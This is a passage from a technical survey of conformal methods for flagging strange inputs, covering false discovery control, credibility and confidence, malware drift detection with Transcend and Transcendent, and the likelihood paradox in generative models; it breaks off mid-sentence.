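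If δ is 10%, the corrected p-values keep the false-alarm rate under the threshold for at least 90% of calibration sets. This holds for all thresholds at once, so a user can choose the threshold after seeing the calibration scores. Given the calibration set, the p-values of new inputs are independent, so for those sets the corrected values can be used with Fisher's method and other tests that require independence.

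Many sequences of bounds would do, and the best ones are tight for small p-values, since those decide what the system flags. The bounds that Bates and colleagues derive from a generalised Simes inequality start at

b₁ = 1 − δ^(2/n) ≈ 2 log(1/δ) / n

With 1000 calibration examples and δ = 10%, the correction raises the smallest p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. A cruder bound that adds the same amount to every p-value would raise the smallest to about 0.04. Even the better correction makes the system flag noticeably fewer inputs. At a 1% threshold, an uncorrected system flags an input that ranks among the 10 strangest of 1001, while a system corrected by the Simes formula flags it only if it ranks among the 4 strangest.

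For a single input, the Simes correction is too strict even with unlimited calibration data. Bates and colleagues therefore also tune a set of bounds by simulation. The tuning takes a few seconds for 10,000 calibration examples, and the resulting loss of detections largely disappears as the calibration set grows.

### When most flags are false

When foreign inputs are rare, most flags can be false even if the system keeps to its stated false-alarm rate. Suppose 10 of 10,000 inputs are foreign, the threshold is set for a 1% false-alarm rate, and the system detects 90% of foreign inputs. It flags 9 foreign inputs and about 100 of the 9990 ordinary ones. Only about 8% of the flags are correct, so a person has to check roughly twelve to find one foreign input.

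A lower threshold would help if the detection rate stayed the same, but in practice the detection rate usually falls too. Reducing the false flags to 9 would take a threshold of about 0.09%, which requires at least 1109 reference examples. Reducing them to 1 would take a threshold of about 0.01%, which requires nearly 10,000.

The right threshold depends on how many foreign inputs arrive, which nobody knows in advance. Procedures that control the false discovery rate set the threshold from the p-values. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are false, where the share counts as zero if there are no flags.

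### Controlling the share of false flags in a batch

The usual procedure for a batch is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (1995). It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most target × k/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

In a batch of 10 with a target of 20%, the limits are 2%, 4%, 6% and so on up to 20%. If the three smallest p-values are 1%, 5% and 5.5% and all the others are above 30%, the procedure flags three inputs. The second p-value is above its limit of 4%, but its input is still flagged because the third p-value is within its limit of 6%. In a batch of m inputs, a cut-off of t flags at most about t × m ordinary ones. With k flags, t = target × k/m, so at most about target × k of them are false.

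Bates and colleagues proved that Benjamini and Hochberg's guarantee holds for p-values that share a calibration set, though it does not hold for every kind of dependence. It holds for them because a strange calibration example can only push all of these p-values up together. The false discovery rate is then at most the target rate times the share of ordinary inputs in the batch.

Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, built the procedure into a library called nonconform. They demonstrated it on Shuttle, a benchmark data set with nine measurements per record, using an isolation forest as the strangeness measure. An isolation forest splits the data at random and gives high scores to records that it can isolate with few splits. With 1000 calibration examples, 18% of the flags were false, against a target of 20%, and the system detected 99% of the outliers.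 This was a single run on an easy data set. They also warn that several popular detectors, including COPOD and ECOD, do not keep a fixed scoring function after training, which makes the p-values invalid.

Bates and colleagues had tested a wider range of data, also using isolation forests and a 20% target. They used a version of the procedure that estimates the share of ordinary inputs and loosens the limits accordingly. The table compares plain p-values with corrected ones at δ = 10%. The "unlucky" column gives the 90th percentile over different training and calibration sets.

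| Data set | False share, average (plain / corrected) | False share, unlucky (plain / corrected) | Detection rate (plain / corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 19.6% / 16.3% | 22.8% / 19.8% | 98.1% / 98.0% |
| Credit card | 19.1% / 16.2% | 22.8% / 20.2% | 67.9% / 61.1% |
| Digits | 20.2% / 5.2% | 26.6% / 17.3% | 41.7% / 9.6% |
| Mammography | 18.7% / 5.6% | 28.6% / 17.0% | 17.6% / 5.9% |
| ALOI | 2.5% / 0.1% | 4.8% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

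The plain p-values meet the target false-alarm rate on average but not for unlucky calibration sets. The correction fixes this, and it removes almost no detections on Shuttle but more than three quarters of them on Digits. One in ten test inputs was an outlier in these experiments, which is far more favourable than one in a thousand.

The false discovery rate is an average over batches, so even a calibration set with a low rate can produce a batch in which a large share of the flags are false. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the actual share of false flags rather than its average.

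Rare foreign inputs cause a more basic difficulty. In the example with 10 foreign inputs among 10,000, flagging ten inputs at a target of 10% requires p-values of at most 0.01%, which in turn requires at least 9999 calibration examples. With 999, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1%, and the procedure can flag either at least 100 inputs or none. To reach 100, about 90 ordinary inputs would have to tie with the ten foreign ones at the smallest possible p-value, but only about ten would be expected to do so. The system would almost always flag nothing, even if its measure ranked all ten foreign inputs above everything else.

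Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, calculated how sharp this limit can be. With 1000 calibration examples, a batch of 1000 and a target of 10%, the procedure must flag at least ten inputs to flag any. A perfect measure detects all the foreign inputs if there are ten, but no measure can achieve an average detection rate above 3.1% if there are only five.

Information about where foreign inputs tend to occur, such as time, place or group, can recover some detections. In *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026) pair each test input with a known ordinary example and divide both p-values by the same weight, which is larger where foreign inputs seem more common. An ordinary test input and its partner are equally likely to have the smaller weighted value, so the number of pairs in which the partner has the smaller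 value, and that value is below a cutoff, estimates the number of false flags. The method adds one to this estimate for safety, divides by the number of pairs in which the test input has the smaller value and falls below the same cutoff, and flags as many of those test inputs as the target allows. This controls the false discovery rate for finite samples, but it requires an extra ordinary example for every test input. Because of the added one, a method with a 10% target flags either no inputs or at least ten.

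The p-value can also depend on context, since a temperature of 25 degrees is ordinary in July but strange in January. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) constructs p-values for inputs that are unusual only given their context.

Sometimes a whole source of data needs to be tested, such as another hospital's X-ray images. Vejling and colleagues test whether the share of foreign examples in a source exceeds a tolerated level, such as 10%. One of their tests counts the source's p-values above a fixed value, and too few of them indicate that the share is too high. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then controls the expected share of rejected sources that were rejected wrongly.

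### Controlling the share of false flags in a stream

An online system cannot sort a batch, because it has to decide about each input before it sees the next. Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, build on methods that treat the permitted error as a budget. Each input gets its own threshold, and the system spends that amount whether or not it flags the input. Flags earn new budget. The method LORD++ keeps the following ratio at or below the target at all times:

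(sum of all thresholds so far) / (number of flags so far, or 1 if there are none)

The sum of the thresholds is a cautious estimate of the number of false flags, because each ordinary input is flagged with a probability of at most its threshold. With a target of 10%, the thresholds up to and including the first flag can total at most 10%. Each later flag raises this limit by another 10 percentage points.

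This budget is tight when foreign inputs are rare. With 999 fixed calibration examples and no random tie-breaking, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1%, so a threshold below that can never produce a flag. The system can therefore give at most 100 inputs a usable threshold before its first flag. If one input in 1000 is foreign, there is about a 90% chance that none of those 100 is foreign. Letting the reference data grow eases the problem because it lowers the smallest possible p-value.

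A variant called SAFFRON deducts from the false-alarm budget only for inputs whose p-values exceed a chosen level λ, and multiplies each deduction by 1/(1 − λ). Inputs with smaller p-values use none of the budget, which preserves more of it when many inputs are foreign.

Lu and colleagues add feedback to LORD++. The sum in LORD++ includes the thresholds of foreign inputs, although flagging those is never a mistake. If a mail sorter later confirms that a flagged image was a K, their method removes its threshold from the sum and can use that amount for later inputs. This also works if feedback comes late or only for flagged inputs, as it often would with a slow or lazy teacher. The thresholds are never lower than those of LORD++, so the system can only gain detections.

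LORD++ also requires each ordinary input's p-value to be independent of all the others, but p-values computed from a shared calibration set are not independent. Lu and colleagues restore independence by updating the calibration data as the stream goes on. They prove a guarantee for these p-values, but it applies to a slightly different quantity, the expected number of false flags divided by the expected number of flags.

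### No guarantee of detection

None of these results guarantees that a system will detect any foreign inputs. As Hennhöfer and Preisach point out, a rule that never flags anything controls the false discovery rate at every level. The ALOI row in the table above comes close to this, with a false share far below the target and a detection rate of zero.

The AUROC, the usual summary of a detector's quality, can hide the problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen foreign input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Hennhöfer and Preisach found that detectors with the same AUROC can differ by tens of percentage points in detection rate under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, because the AUROC reflects the whole ranking while the procedure depends on how many foreign inputs score higher than nearly all ordinary ones. Detection rates also varied widely between calibration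 sets of the same size.

When reference data are scarce, reusing them can improve detection. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, trained 100 models on random resamples of the reference data and scored each reference example only with models that had not been trained on it, so all the examples could be used in the ranking. On WBC, a data set of 223 records, this raised the detection rate of a nearest-neighbour measure from 7.2% to 63.8%. The false share rose from 3.4% to 7.8%, still under the target of 10%. On Mammography, which has 11,183 records, the detection rate of an isolation forest rose only from 3.6% to 5.8%.

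This gain comes without the finite-sample proof because the models train on overlapping data. In one case, a variant's false share reached 18.9%, nearly twice the target. That variant compared the reference scores with a new score from a different model, which was trained on all the reference data.

A user can rarely measure the detection rate in advance, because that would require a representative sample of future foreign inputs. However, the calibration set size, batch size and target determine the smallest nonzero number of inputs the procedure can flag in a batch. If that minimum is far above the expected number of foreign inputs, a better strangeness measure will not help, and the system needs more calibration data or a looser target.

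## Low credibility as a warning about a prediction

A known false-alarm rate limits how often a system flags ordinary inputs, but users mostly want to know whether its answer is right. A classifier can also use conformal p-values to help judge this. It tries every possible label on the new object and checks how well the best label fits and how poorly the others fit.

### Confidence and credibility

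The digit reader labels a new image with each digit from 0 to 9 in turn and computes the p-value of each labelled example. It predicts the digit with the largest p-value. Credibility is this largest p-value, and confidence is one minus the second-largest. Gammerman and Vovk computed both for the USPS test images, using a support vector machine with all 7291 training images as reference data. The table shows three of their results.

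| True digit | Best label | Second-best label | Confidence | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 (p-value 100%) | 1 (0.11%) | 99.89% | 100% |
| 6 | 4 (1.43%) | 2 (1.07%) | 98.93% | 1.43% |
| 9 | 9 (100%) | 1 (0.27%) | 99.73% | 100% |

The system misread the second image, a 6, as a 4. Its confidence was almost as high as for the other two images, because every digit except 4 had a p-value of 1.07% or less. But the label 4 also fitted poorly, since only about 104 of the 7292 images, including the new one, had strangeness scores at least as high as the new image's under that label. The true label, 6, had a p-value of 0.38%. Gammerman and Vovk suggest that the image may be very different from all the training images, which would make it look strange under any label.

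Credibility measures how well the predicted label fits, and confidence measures how poorly the alternatives fit. If a prediction is wrong, the true label's p-value is at most one minus the confidence. For ordinary inputs, the system therefore makes a prediction that is both wrong and has at least 99% confidence no more than 1% of the time. This limit applies to ordinary inputs as a whole, so a particular prediction with 99% confidence does not necessarily have a 99% chance of being right.

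Confidence is especially misleading for strange objects. The second-largest p-value cannot exceed the largest, so confidence is at least one minus credibility. A letter K with a credibility of 0.1% therefore gets a confidence of at least 99.9%. Anyone who looked only at confidence would trust the system most on the objects it has the least basis for judging. Gammerman and Vovk recommend trusting a prediction only if its confidence is close to 100% and its credibility is not low, for example not below 5%. This rule works only if the strangeness measure gives strange objects high values. The nearest-neighbour ratio, for example, can leave a distant object with high credibility.

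### The empty prediction set

A prediction set contains every label whose p-value exceeds the chosen threshold. For the misread 6, the set changes with the threshold as follows.

| Threshold | Prediction set |
|---|---|
| 0.35% | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 |
| 0.5% | 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 9 |
| 1% | 2, 4 |
| 1.2% | 4 |
| 2% | empty |

The set is empty exactly when the credibility is at or below the threshold, so an empty set is the same warning as low credibility, but at a fixed threshold. Gammerman and Vovk advise against relying on a single threshold. When the set is empty, they suggest finding the range of thresholds that leaves exactly one label. Here that range runs only from 1.07% to 1.43%, so the preference for the label 4 is weak.

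Low credibility is rare on ordinary data. Credibility is the largest p-value among the labels the system tries, and the true label is one of them, so credibility is never lower than the true label's p-value. If credibility is 1% or less, the true label's p-value is too, and for exchangeable data the probability of that is at most 1%. The system therefore gives an empty set for at most 1% of ordinary digits at that threshold. The argument doesn't apply to the letter K, because none of the ten labels is true for it.

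The actual rate can be far below this cap. An odd-looking 7 may have a low p-value as a 7 but a higher one as a 1. Its prediction set is then {1}, and the system gives a wrong answer without a warning. In the iris samples described earlier, the support vector score produced almost no empty sets.

An empty set cannot contain the true label, so it counts as an error. With random tie-breaking, a 5% threshold should produce about 50 errors in 1000 ordinary inputs. If 30 of those errors are empty sets, only about 20 non-empty sets will be wrong.

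### Classification with a reject option

A classifier with a reject option may make no prediction for some objects. C. K. Chow studied such classifiers in 1957, and the best-known rule rejects an object if its most probable label is not probable enough. That rule detects objects for which the top labels are about equally probable, but it can miss strange objects.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses prediction sets to distinguish novel objects from ambiguous ones. The classifier has two possible labels and answers only when the set contains exactly one. It rejects the object as novel if the set is empty and as ambiguous if the set contains both labels.

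They also calculate how often the accepted answers are wrong. Empty sets are always errors and sets with both labels never are, so

threshold = P(empty) + P(one label) × (error rate of the accepted answers)

and therefore

error rate of the accepted answers = (threshold − P(empty)) / P(one label)

With a threshold of 5%, the expected number of errors in 1000 inputs is 50. If 30 of the sets are empty, 100 contain both labels and 870 contain one, the empty sets account for 30 errors, so the 870 accepted answers should have an error rate of (50 − 30)/870, or 2.3%. But if no sets are empty and 600 contain both labels, all 50 expected errors fall on the 400 accepted answers, and their error rate is 12.5%. A 5% threshold alone therefore does not guarantee that 95% of the accepted answers are right.

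Users can estimate this error rate by counting the empty and single-label sets, without knowing any true labels. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues tested the estimate on three data sets and found it noisy at high thresholds, where many sets are empty and the system accepts few answers. In one test, which used a nearest-neighbour measure and 100 initial training examples from a data set on biodegradable chemicals, the system rejected about 60% of objects or more at every threshold.

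The formula is exact only in the online protocol. With a fixed calibration set, the threshold must be lower in case that set is unrepresentative. For 500 calibration examples, the threshold must be about 0.2% to keep the total error rate under 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets.

Foreign inputs make the estimated error rate too low. Suppose 40 of 1000 inputs are foreign and all 40 get empty sets at a 5% threshold. The 960 ordinary inputs produce 48 errors, of which 5 are empty sets, and the other 955 ordinary inputs get one label each. These 955 accepted answers contain 43 errors, or 4.5%. The formula subtracts all 45 empty sets from the 50 expected errors, which leaves 5 errors, or 0.5%. The estimate is too low even though all the foreign inputs were flagged, because the formula treats the empty sets they received as errors on ordinary inputs.

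### Strange inputs and wrong predictions

A prediction can be correct for a strange input and wrong for a typical one. The table gives the four cases that matter for a warning.

| Input and prediction | Example | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Strange and wrong | The 6 read as a 4 | Low credibility |
| Strange but right | An oddly written 6 read as a 6 | Low credibility, though the warning is unnecessary |
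| Ordinary but ambiguous | A patient whose symptoms fit two diagnoses | Reduced confidence, or several labels in the set |
| Ordinary-looking and wrong | Malicious software that resembles harmless software | None until the true label arrives |

One patient in the hospital records on abdominal pain that Gammerman and Vovk used had a p-value of 80.56% for dyspepsia, the correct diagnosis. The second-highest p-value was 5.72%, for cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. The credibility of 80.56% gives no reason to think the patient unusual, but the confidence of 94.28% shows that a second diagnosis should be considered. At a 5% threshold the prediction set contains both diagnoses, at 10% it contains only dyspepsia, and at 1% it contains five diagnoses. Another medical test might settle this case, but more examples of strange patients would not.

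A wrong prediction can have both high credibility and high confidence when the input looks ordinary. Jordaney (2019), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats*, examined BotFinder, a program that assigns network traffic to families of malware. For the Bifrose family, BotFinder's wrong decisions had high credibility and very high confidence on average, because the families overlapped in the features it used. Deliberate evasion can produce the same result. *MLDEMON* (2021), a study of how to monitor deployed models, warns that any policy that asks for expert labels only when features look anomalous "can fail both silently and catastrophically".

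A warning's practical value therefore depends on how often flagged predictions are wrong compared with unflagged ones. Some of the most detailed evidence on this comes from malware detection.

### Transcend

Malware authors change their programs to avoid detection, so a classifier trained on old malware becomes less accurate over time. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) describes a system intended to detect this decline before the classifier starts making consistently poor decisions. The system rejects some of the classifier's predictions but does not change any of them.

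For each new program, Transcend computes a p-value by comparing the program's strangeness score with those of earlier examples of the predicted class. It calls this p-value credibility, although the program's p-value for another class could be larger. Transcend then searches for a threshold for each class that separates right from wrong predictions on the calibration data, subject to a limit such as the share of predictions it must keep. Because the thresholds are tuned for performance, they do not fix a false-alarm rate in advance.

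The Android test used Drebin, a support vector machine that classifies apps by features such as permissions and network addresses. Jordaney trained it on apps from 2010 to 2012 and tested it on 4500 benign and 4500 malicious apps from Marvin, a collection that includes apps up to 2014. Drebin misclassified 32% of the test apps, nearly always by labeling malware as benign. Transcend then divided the predictions as follows.

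| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 5867 | 506 | 7.9% |
| Rejected | 241 | 2386 | 90.8% |

In this test, a rejection was thus strong evidence of an error. Transcend rejected about five in six of the wrong predictions, along with 241 correct ones. It kept 504 malicious apps that Drebin had classified as benign. The share of malware that Drebin detected rose from 36% before rejection to 76% among the kept apps because Transcend had removed 2386 undetected malicious apps from the count. The number of detected malicious apps stayed at 1610.

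In a second test, Jordaney left the Tracur family out of the training data for a Windows malware classifier. The p-values of the Tracur programs were all close to zero, but the classifier gave some of the programs a probability above 50% of belonging to a wrong family.

The Android test was probably too easy. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) point out in *Transcending Transcend* that it joined two separately collected data sets, which can differ for reasons unrelated to the evolution of malware. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the distributions of features differed between training and test malware. The divergence was 697 in the original test and averaged 190 in their own data, which came from a single repository.

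### Transcendent, the successor

Barbero and colleagues also made the method faster. The original trains a new classifier for every training example, which they estimated would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. One version of Transcendent, their successor to it, splits the data once into training and calibration sets, and took 11.5 hours. Another divides the data into ten parts, trains ten classifiers that each leave out a different part for calibration, and accepts a prediction only if most of them accept it.

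They trained on Android apps from 2014 and tested month by month on apps from 2015 to 2018. The full dataset had 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious apps. They chose the thresholds that gave the best results on kept predictions while rejecting less than 15% of the calibration data. The table shows the F1 score averaged over the 48 test months. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of malware that a classifier detects with the share of apps it flags as malware that really are malware.

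| Version | Basis for rejection | All predictions | Kept | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One split | Credibility | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0.000 |
| One split | Credibility and confidence | 0.440 | 0.887 | 0.000 |
| One split | Classifier's probability | 0.405 | 0.388 | 0.426 |
| Ten parts | Credibility | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.064 |
| Ten parts | Credibility and confidence | 0.483 | 0.962 | 0.063 |
| Ten parts | Classifier's probability | 0.455 | 0.532 | 0.410 |

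The F1 scores of zero mean only that the rejected predictions included no correctly detected malware, because F1 gives no credit for correctly recognising benign apps. They don't support Barbero and colleagues' conclusion that every rejected prediction would have been wrong. In Jordaney's earlier test, the rejected predictions would also have scored zero, although 241 of them were right.

It is also unclear why the probabilities did so much worse. The strangeness score for a support vector machine is minus the distance from the boundary between the classes. For a single machine, both the p-value and the probability of the predicted class rise with that distance, so suitable thresholds on either could in principle reject the same apps. The difference in the one-split version probably comes more from how the thresholds were chosen than from extra information in the p-values.

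Like the simplified support vector score described earlier, this score can miss a strange object that lies far from the boundary. The Android results therefore show that much of the new malware fell close to the boundary, where Transcendent could reject it. They are weaker evidence that Transcendent would detect an app that is strange in some other way.

Two further tests used different classifiers. On Windows malware from 2017, Transcendent rejected many more programs during a sudden change in the sixth month and made no additional errors. On PDF files collected over five weeks in 2012, which changed much less, it raised the F1 of the kept predictions to 1.0, and almost all the predictions it rejected were wrong. The classifier's probabilities also worked much better on these files than on the Android apps.

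According to *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026), Chow and colleagues used the same data in 2023 to find out which malware families contributed most to the changes.

### What a system can do with a warning

The simplest response to low credibility is to withhold the prediction. Zwart (2026) stresses in *Conformal Tradeoffs* that a guaranteed error rate for prediction sets does not determine how often a system will answer or how often its answers will be wrong. Both rates need measuring before anyone relies on the system.

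A person or another system still has to handle the withheld cases. In its test, Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day, well below the 80 a day that an average company could label by hand, according to an estimate cited by Barbero and colleagues. But the whole collection contained only about 140 apps per day. Jordaney mentions that the security company McAfee had to analyse a million files a day, and rejecting 15% of those would leave 150,000 cases to handle each day.

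Passing a case to a person helps only if that person can judge it better than the system can. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that it remains unclear how useful prediction sets are for human decisions, because a guarantee about the sets has no simple connection to people's goals and strategies. From an empty set, a doctor learns that the patient is unusual but gets no suggested diagnosis.

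A system can sometimes take a milder action instead. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a website that looks for fake accounts. If the website accepts the classifier's verdict that an account is fake, it can demand proof of identity. If it rejects the verdict as unreliable, it can ask the owner to solve a simple puzzle at the next login, which takes a genuine user very little effort.

The system can also ask for the true label and learn from it. *DRMD* (2025), a study of malware detection, notes that methods for rejecting predictions and methods for choosing which examples to label can often replace each other. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) adapted Transcendent to select apps for labelling within a monthly budget. *ActDroid* (2024), an online malware detector that requests selected labels, needed up to 76% less labelled data. *CITADEL* (2025) combines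 label requests with learning from unlabelled apps, and outperformed earlier detectors on four Android data sets.

If the system requests labels only for flagged inputs, it will miss ordinary-looking errors such as the 504 malicious apps that Transcend let through. Labelling a small random sample of the unflagged inputs would show how common those errors are.

Jordaney retrained Drebin after adding the 2627 rejected apps, with their true labels, to its training data. On a new batch of 4500 benign and 4500 malicious apps, the retrained classifier detected 94% of the malware, compared with 36% on the first batch before retraining. It also misclassified 87 benign apps, up from 2. Adding other recent apps might also have helped, so the improvement does not show that strangeness is the best way to choose apps for retraining.

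Retraining a system on its own predicted labels is riskier. DroidEvolver, another Android detector, updates itself this way. In a two-year test by Barbero and colleagues, it remained fairly stable for 20 months and then deteriorated as it trained on its own incorrect labels. The researchers recommend treating a rising share of rejected predictions as a sign that the classifier needs retraining.

### Wider intervals in regression

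Confidence and credibility are not much use in regression, where the label is a number such as the price of a house. If £200,000 fits well, £200,001 fits almost equally well, so the second-largest p-value is close to the largest and, as Gammerman and Vovk point out, confidence is typically near zero.

Credibility fails for a different reason. The usual strangeness score is the distance between the label and the model's prediction. With a fixed model, the predicted price always has a score of zero and therefore a p-value of 100%. Every house then has a credibility of 100%, even a castle in a data set of terraced houses. The prediction interval, which contains all prices with p-values above the threshold, is never empty and has the same width for every house.

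The interval can instead widen for difficult objects if the score divides the error by an estimate of difficulty:

α = |y − ŷ| / σ

Here y is the label, ŷ is the prediction and σ is the estimated difficulty. If the calibration data give a cut-off of q for α, the interval is ŷ ± qσ. With q = £15,000, a terraced house with σ = 1 gets an interval of ±£15,000, and a castle with σ = 3 gets ±£45,000. σ can be the object's distance from its nearest neighbours, so that stranger objects get wider intervals. The guarantee still holds only on average over all ordinary inputs, so it doesn't ensure that the castle's interval is wide enough.

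*Target Strangeness* (Bose, Ethier and Guinand, 2024) uses a different kind of strangeness. It estimates the density of the labels of an object's nearest neighbours in the training data, and sets σ to one minus the density at the predicted value. If the model predicts £900,000 for a house whose nearest neighbours all sold for about £200,000, the density is low, so σ is high and the interval widens. With the paper's kernel and bandwidth, the density cannot exceed about 0.53, so σ lies between about 0.47 and 1, and the widest interval can be only about 2.1 times as wide as the narrowest.

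On house prices, with a nominal confidence level of 90%, the average interval was 11% narrower than when σ was the standard deviation of the neighbours' labels. The error rates were similar, at 10.2% and 10.1%. Bose and colleagues also predicted how much radio signals weaken on their way to a receiver, using measurements from the United Kingdom and holding out London for testing. The average interval width fell from 25.4 to 24.3 decibels, but some of this reduction came from lower coverage, as the share of true values inside the intervals fell from 89.9% to 89.2%.

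Target Strangeness can miss an object that is merely far from the training data. Every object has nearest neighbours, however distant. For a distant object, a model based on decision trees, like the one in the radio test, tends to predict values similar to those at the edge of the data. The prediction then agrees with the neighbours' labels, so the interval stays narrow.

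## Untypical inputs and out-of-distribution inputs

Flagged inputs are often out-of-distribution, as was much of the new malware that Transcendent rejected. But a detector can also flag an input from the same distribution as the earlier data, or miss one from a different distribution, because it relies on the input's strangeness score and not on its source.

### Five terms and four hard cases

An input is untypical if its conformal p-value is at or below the chosen threshold. This depends on the strangeness measure and the reference data, so the same letter K can be untypical under one measure and typical under another. An outlier is an input that differs greatly from most of the data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that an outlier can come from a sparse region of the training distribution, so it does not necessarily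 mean that the source has changed.

An out-of-distribution input comes from a distribution Q that differs from the distribution P of the reference data. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines two common forms. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the label for a given input does not, so Q(x) ≠ P(x) while Q(y|x) = P(y|x). With a novel class, the true label never occurs in the reference distribution, so P(y) = 0. Many papers call the novel-class form semantic shift, although *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses that term more broadly for a change in the relationship between inputs and labels.

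*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats new categories and changed conditions as separate axes. A system that has never learned about bicycles needs a detector for new categories, while one that has only worked by day needs a different detector when used at night, because the categories are familiar but its performance may drop. An input can also differ on both axes, as a letter K from a new scanner would for a system that has learned only digits.

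The digit reader from earlier sections gives four hard cases.

| Input | Source | Kind of difference | Likely strangeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A badly written 6 | Same | Outlier | High |
| A letter K | Foreign | Novel class | High, if the features separate letters from digits |
| A clear 4 from a new scanner | Foreign | Covariate shift | High only if the measure responds to what the scanner changed |
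| A letter O that looks exactly like a zero | Foreign | Novel class | Ordinary |

The flag tests whether the new input is exchangeable with the reference data, using only the rank of one score. Flagging the badly written 6 is a false alarm, because the image came from the usual source, but it may still be a useful warning, since the system may well misread the image. Flagging the clear 4 correctly detects a foreign source, though the system's prediction may be right anyway. The system flags the O no more often than a zero of the same shape.

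*Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guerin, Delmas and colleagues, 2023) proposes judging a monitor by how well it discards wrong predictions. In the experiments, very good results at detecting out-of-distribution inputs could give a false impression of safety and did not show which monitor was best at detecting wrong predictions.

Whether an input looks ordinary also depends on the features. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, and showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to learn what separates a dog from a cat, and the two overlapped heavily in its features. A distance score on those features had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

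### Unlikely and untypical

Many strangeness measures equate strangeness with low probability, which can fail badly when objects have many features. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Yet anyone who saw that sequence would doubt that the coin had this bias, because nearly all the sequences such a coin produces have between 45 and 75 heads.

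A Gaussian distribution in many dimensions behaves the same way. Suppose each of the 256 pixels in a 16-by-16 image is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 (mid-grey) and standard deviation 1. The density is highest at the image whose pixels are all exactly mid-grey. The squared distance of a draw from that image is a sum of 256 squares that average 1, so the distance is usually close to √256 = 16, and it is nearly always between 14 and 18. The density at the mid-grey image is more than 10⁵⁵ times the density at distance 16, but the image is untypical because the region around it is so small that it contains almost no probability.

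Suppose a foreign source has the same centre but half the spread. Its images lie at a distance of about 8 from the centre, where the reference density is more than 10⁴¹ times as high as at 16. A measure based on low density would keep its false-alarm rate, but it would detect none of the foreign images because it would rate practically all of them as less strange than every ordinary one.

### The likelihood debate

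Before 2018, several researchers had proposed training a model of the data's density and refusing to make predictions where the density is low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* using Glow, a generative model that can compute the exact density of any image. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of things like frogs, ships and trucks, and then gave it SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

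Glow needed an average of 3.464 bits per colour value to encode new CIFAR-10 images, but only 2.389 for the house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, which here is the density that the model assigns to an image. With 3072 colour values per image, the gap is about 3300 bits, a factor of 2³³⁰⁰ in density. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same reversal, and so did Glow when it was trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. The reversal did not occur when Glow was trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs, which received a lower likelihood. For a simplified version of Glow, the 2018 paper explains the effect partly by the location and variance of the two data sets, much as in the example with half the spread.

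Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, responded with a test that also treats an unusually high likelihood as strange. For a single image, the score is

|−log p(x) − H|

where H is the average of −log p over the training data. In the Gaussian example, the uniform grey image scores 128 and the images with half the spread score about 96, while ordinary images rarely score above 30.

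The test works much better on batches, using the average of −log p over the images in each batch. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it detected 42% of pairs of house-number images and all batches of ten, with about 1% false alarms. It detected only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes. When Glow was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the CIFAR images had almost the same likelihoods as new portraits, and the test could not separate them.

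These failures are unsurprising because the test reduces the whole image to one number. In the Gaussian example, an image whose 256 pixels all equal 1 lies at distance exactly 16, so the test accepts it as typical. Yet the image is a uniform patch of slightly lighter grey, which independent pixels would never produce in practice. Li and colleagues add that different notions of typicality can lead to very different detectors, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

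*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) generalised the typicality test and concluded that the earlier failures need not mean that the models were badly fitted. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) proposes that the density peaks sharply around simple images, in a region with so little volume that it holds almost no probability. Its method accepts an image only if the image's likelihood is high and the surrounding region has enough dimensions to hold a non-negligible share of the probability.

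### Why a perfect density model would not be enough

Suppose someone knew the reference density p exactly. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an object x is foreign are

(q(x) / p(x)) × (foreign share / ordinary share)

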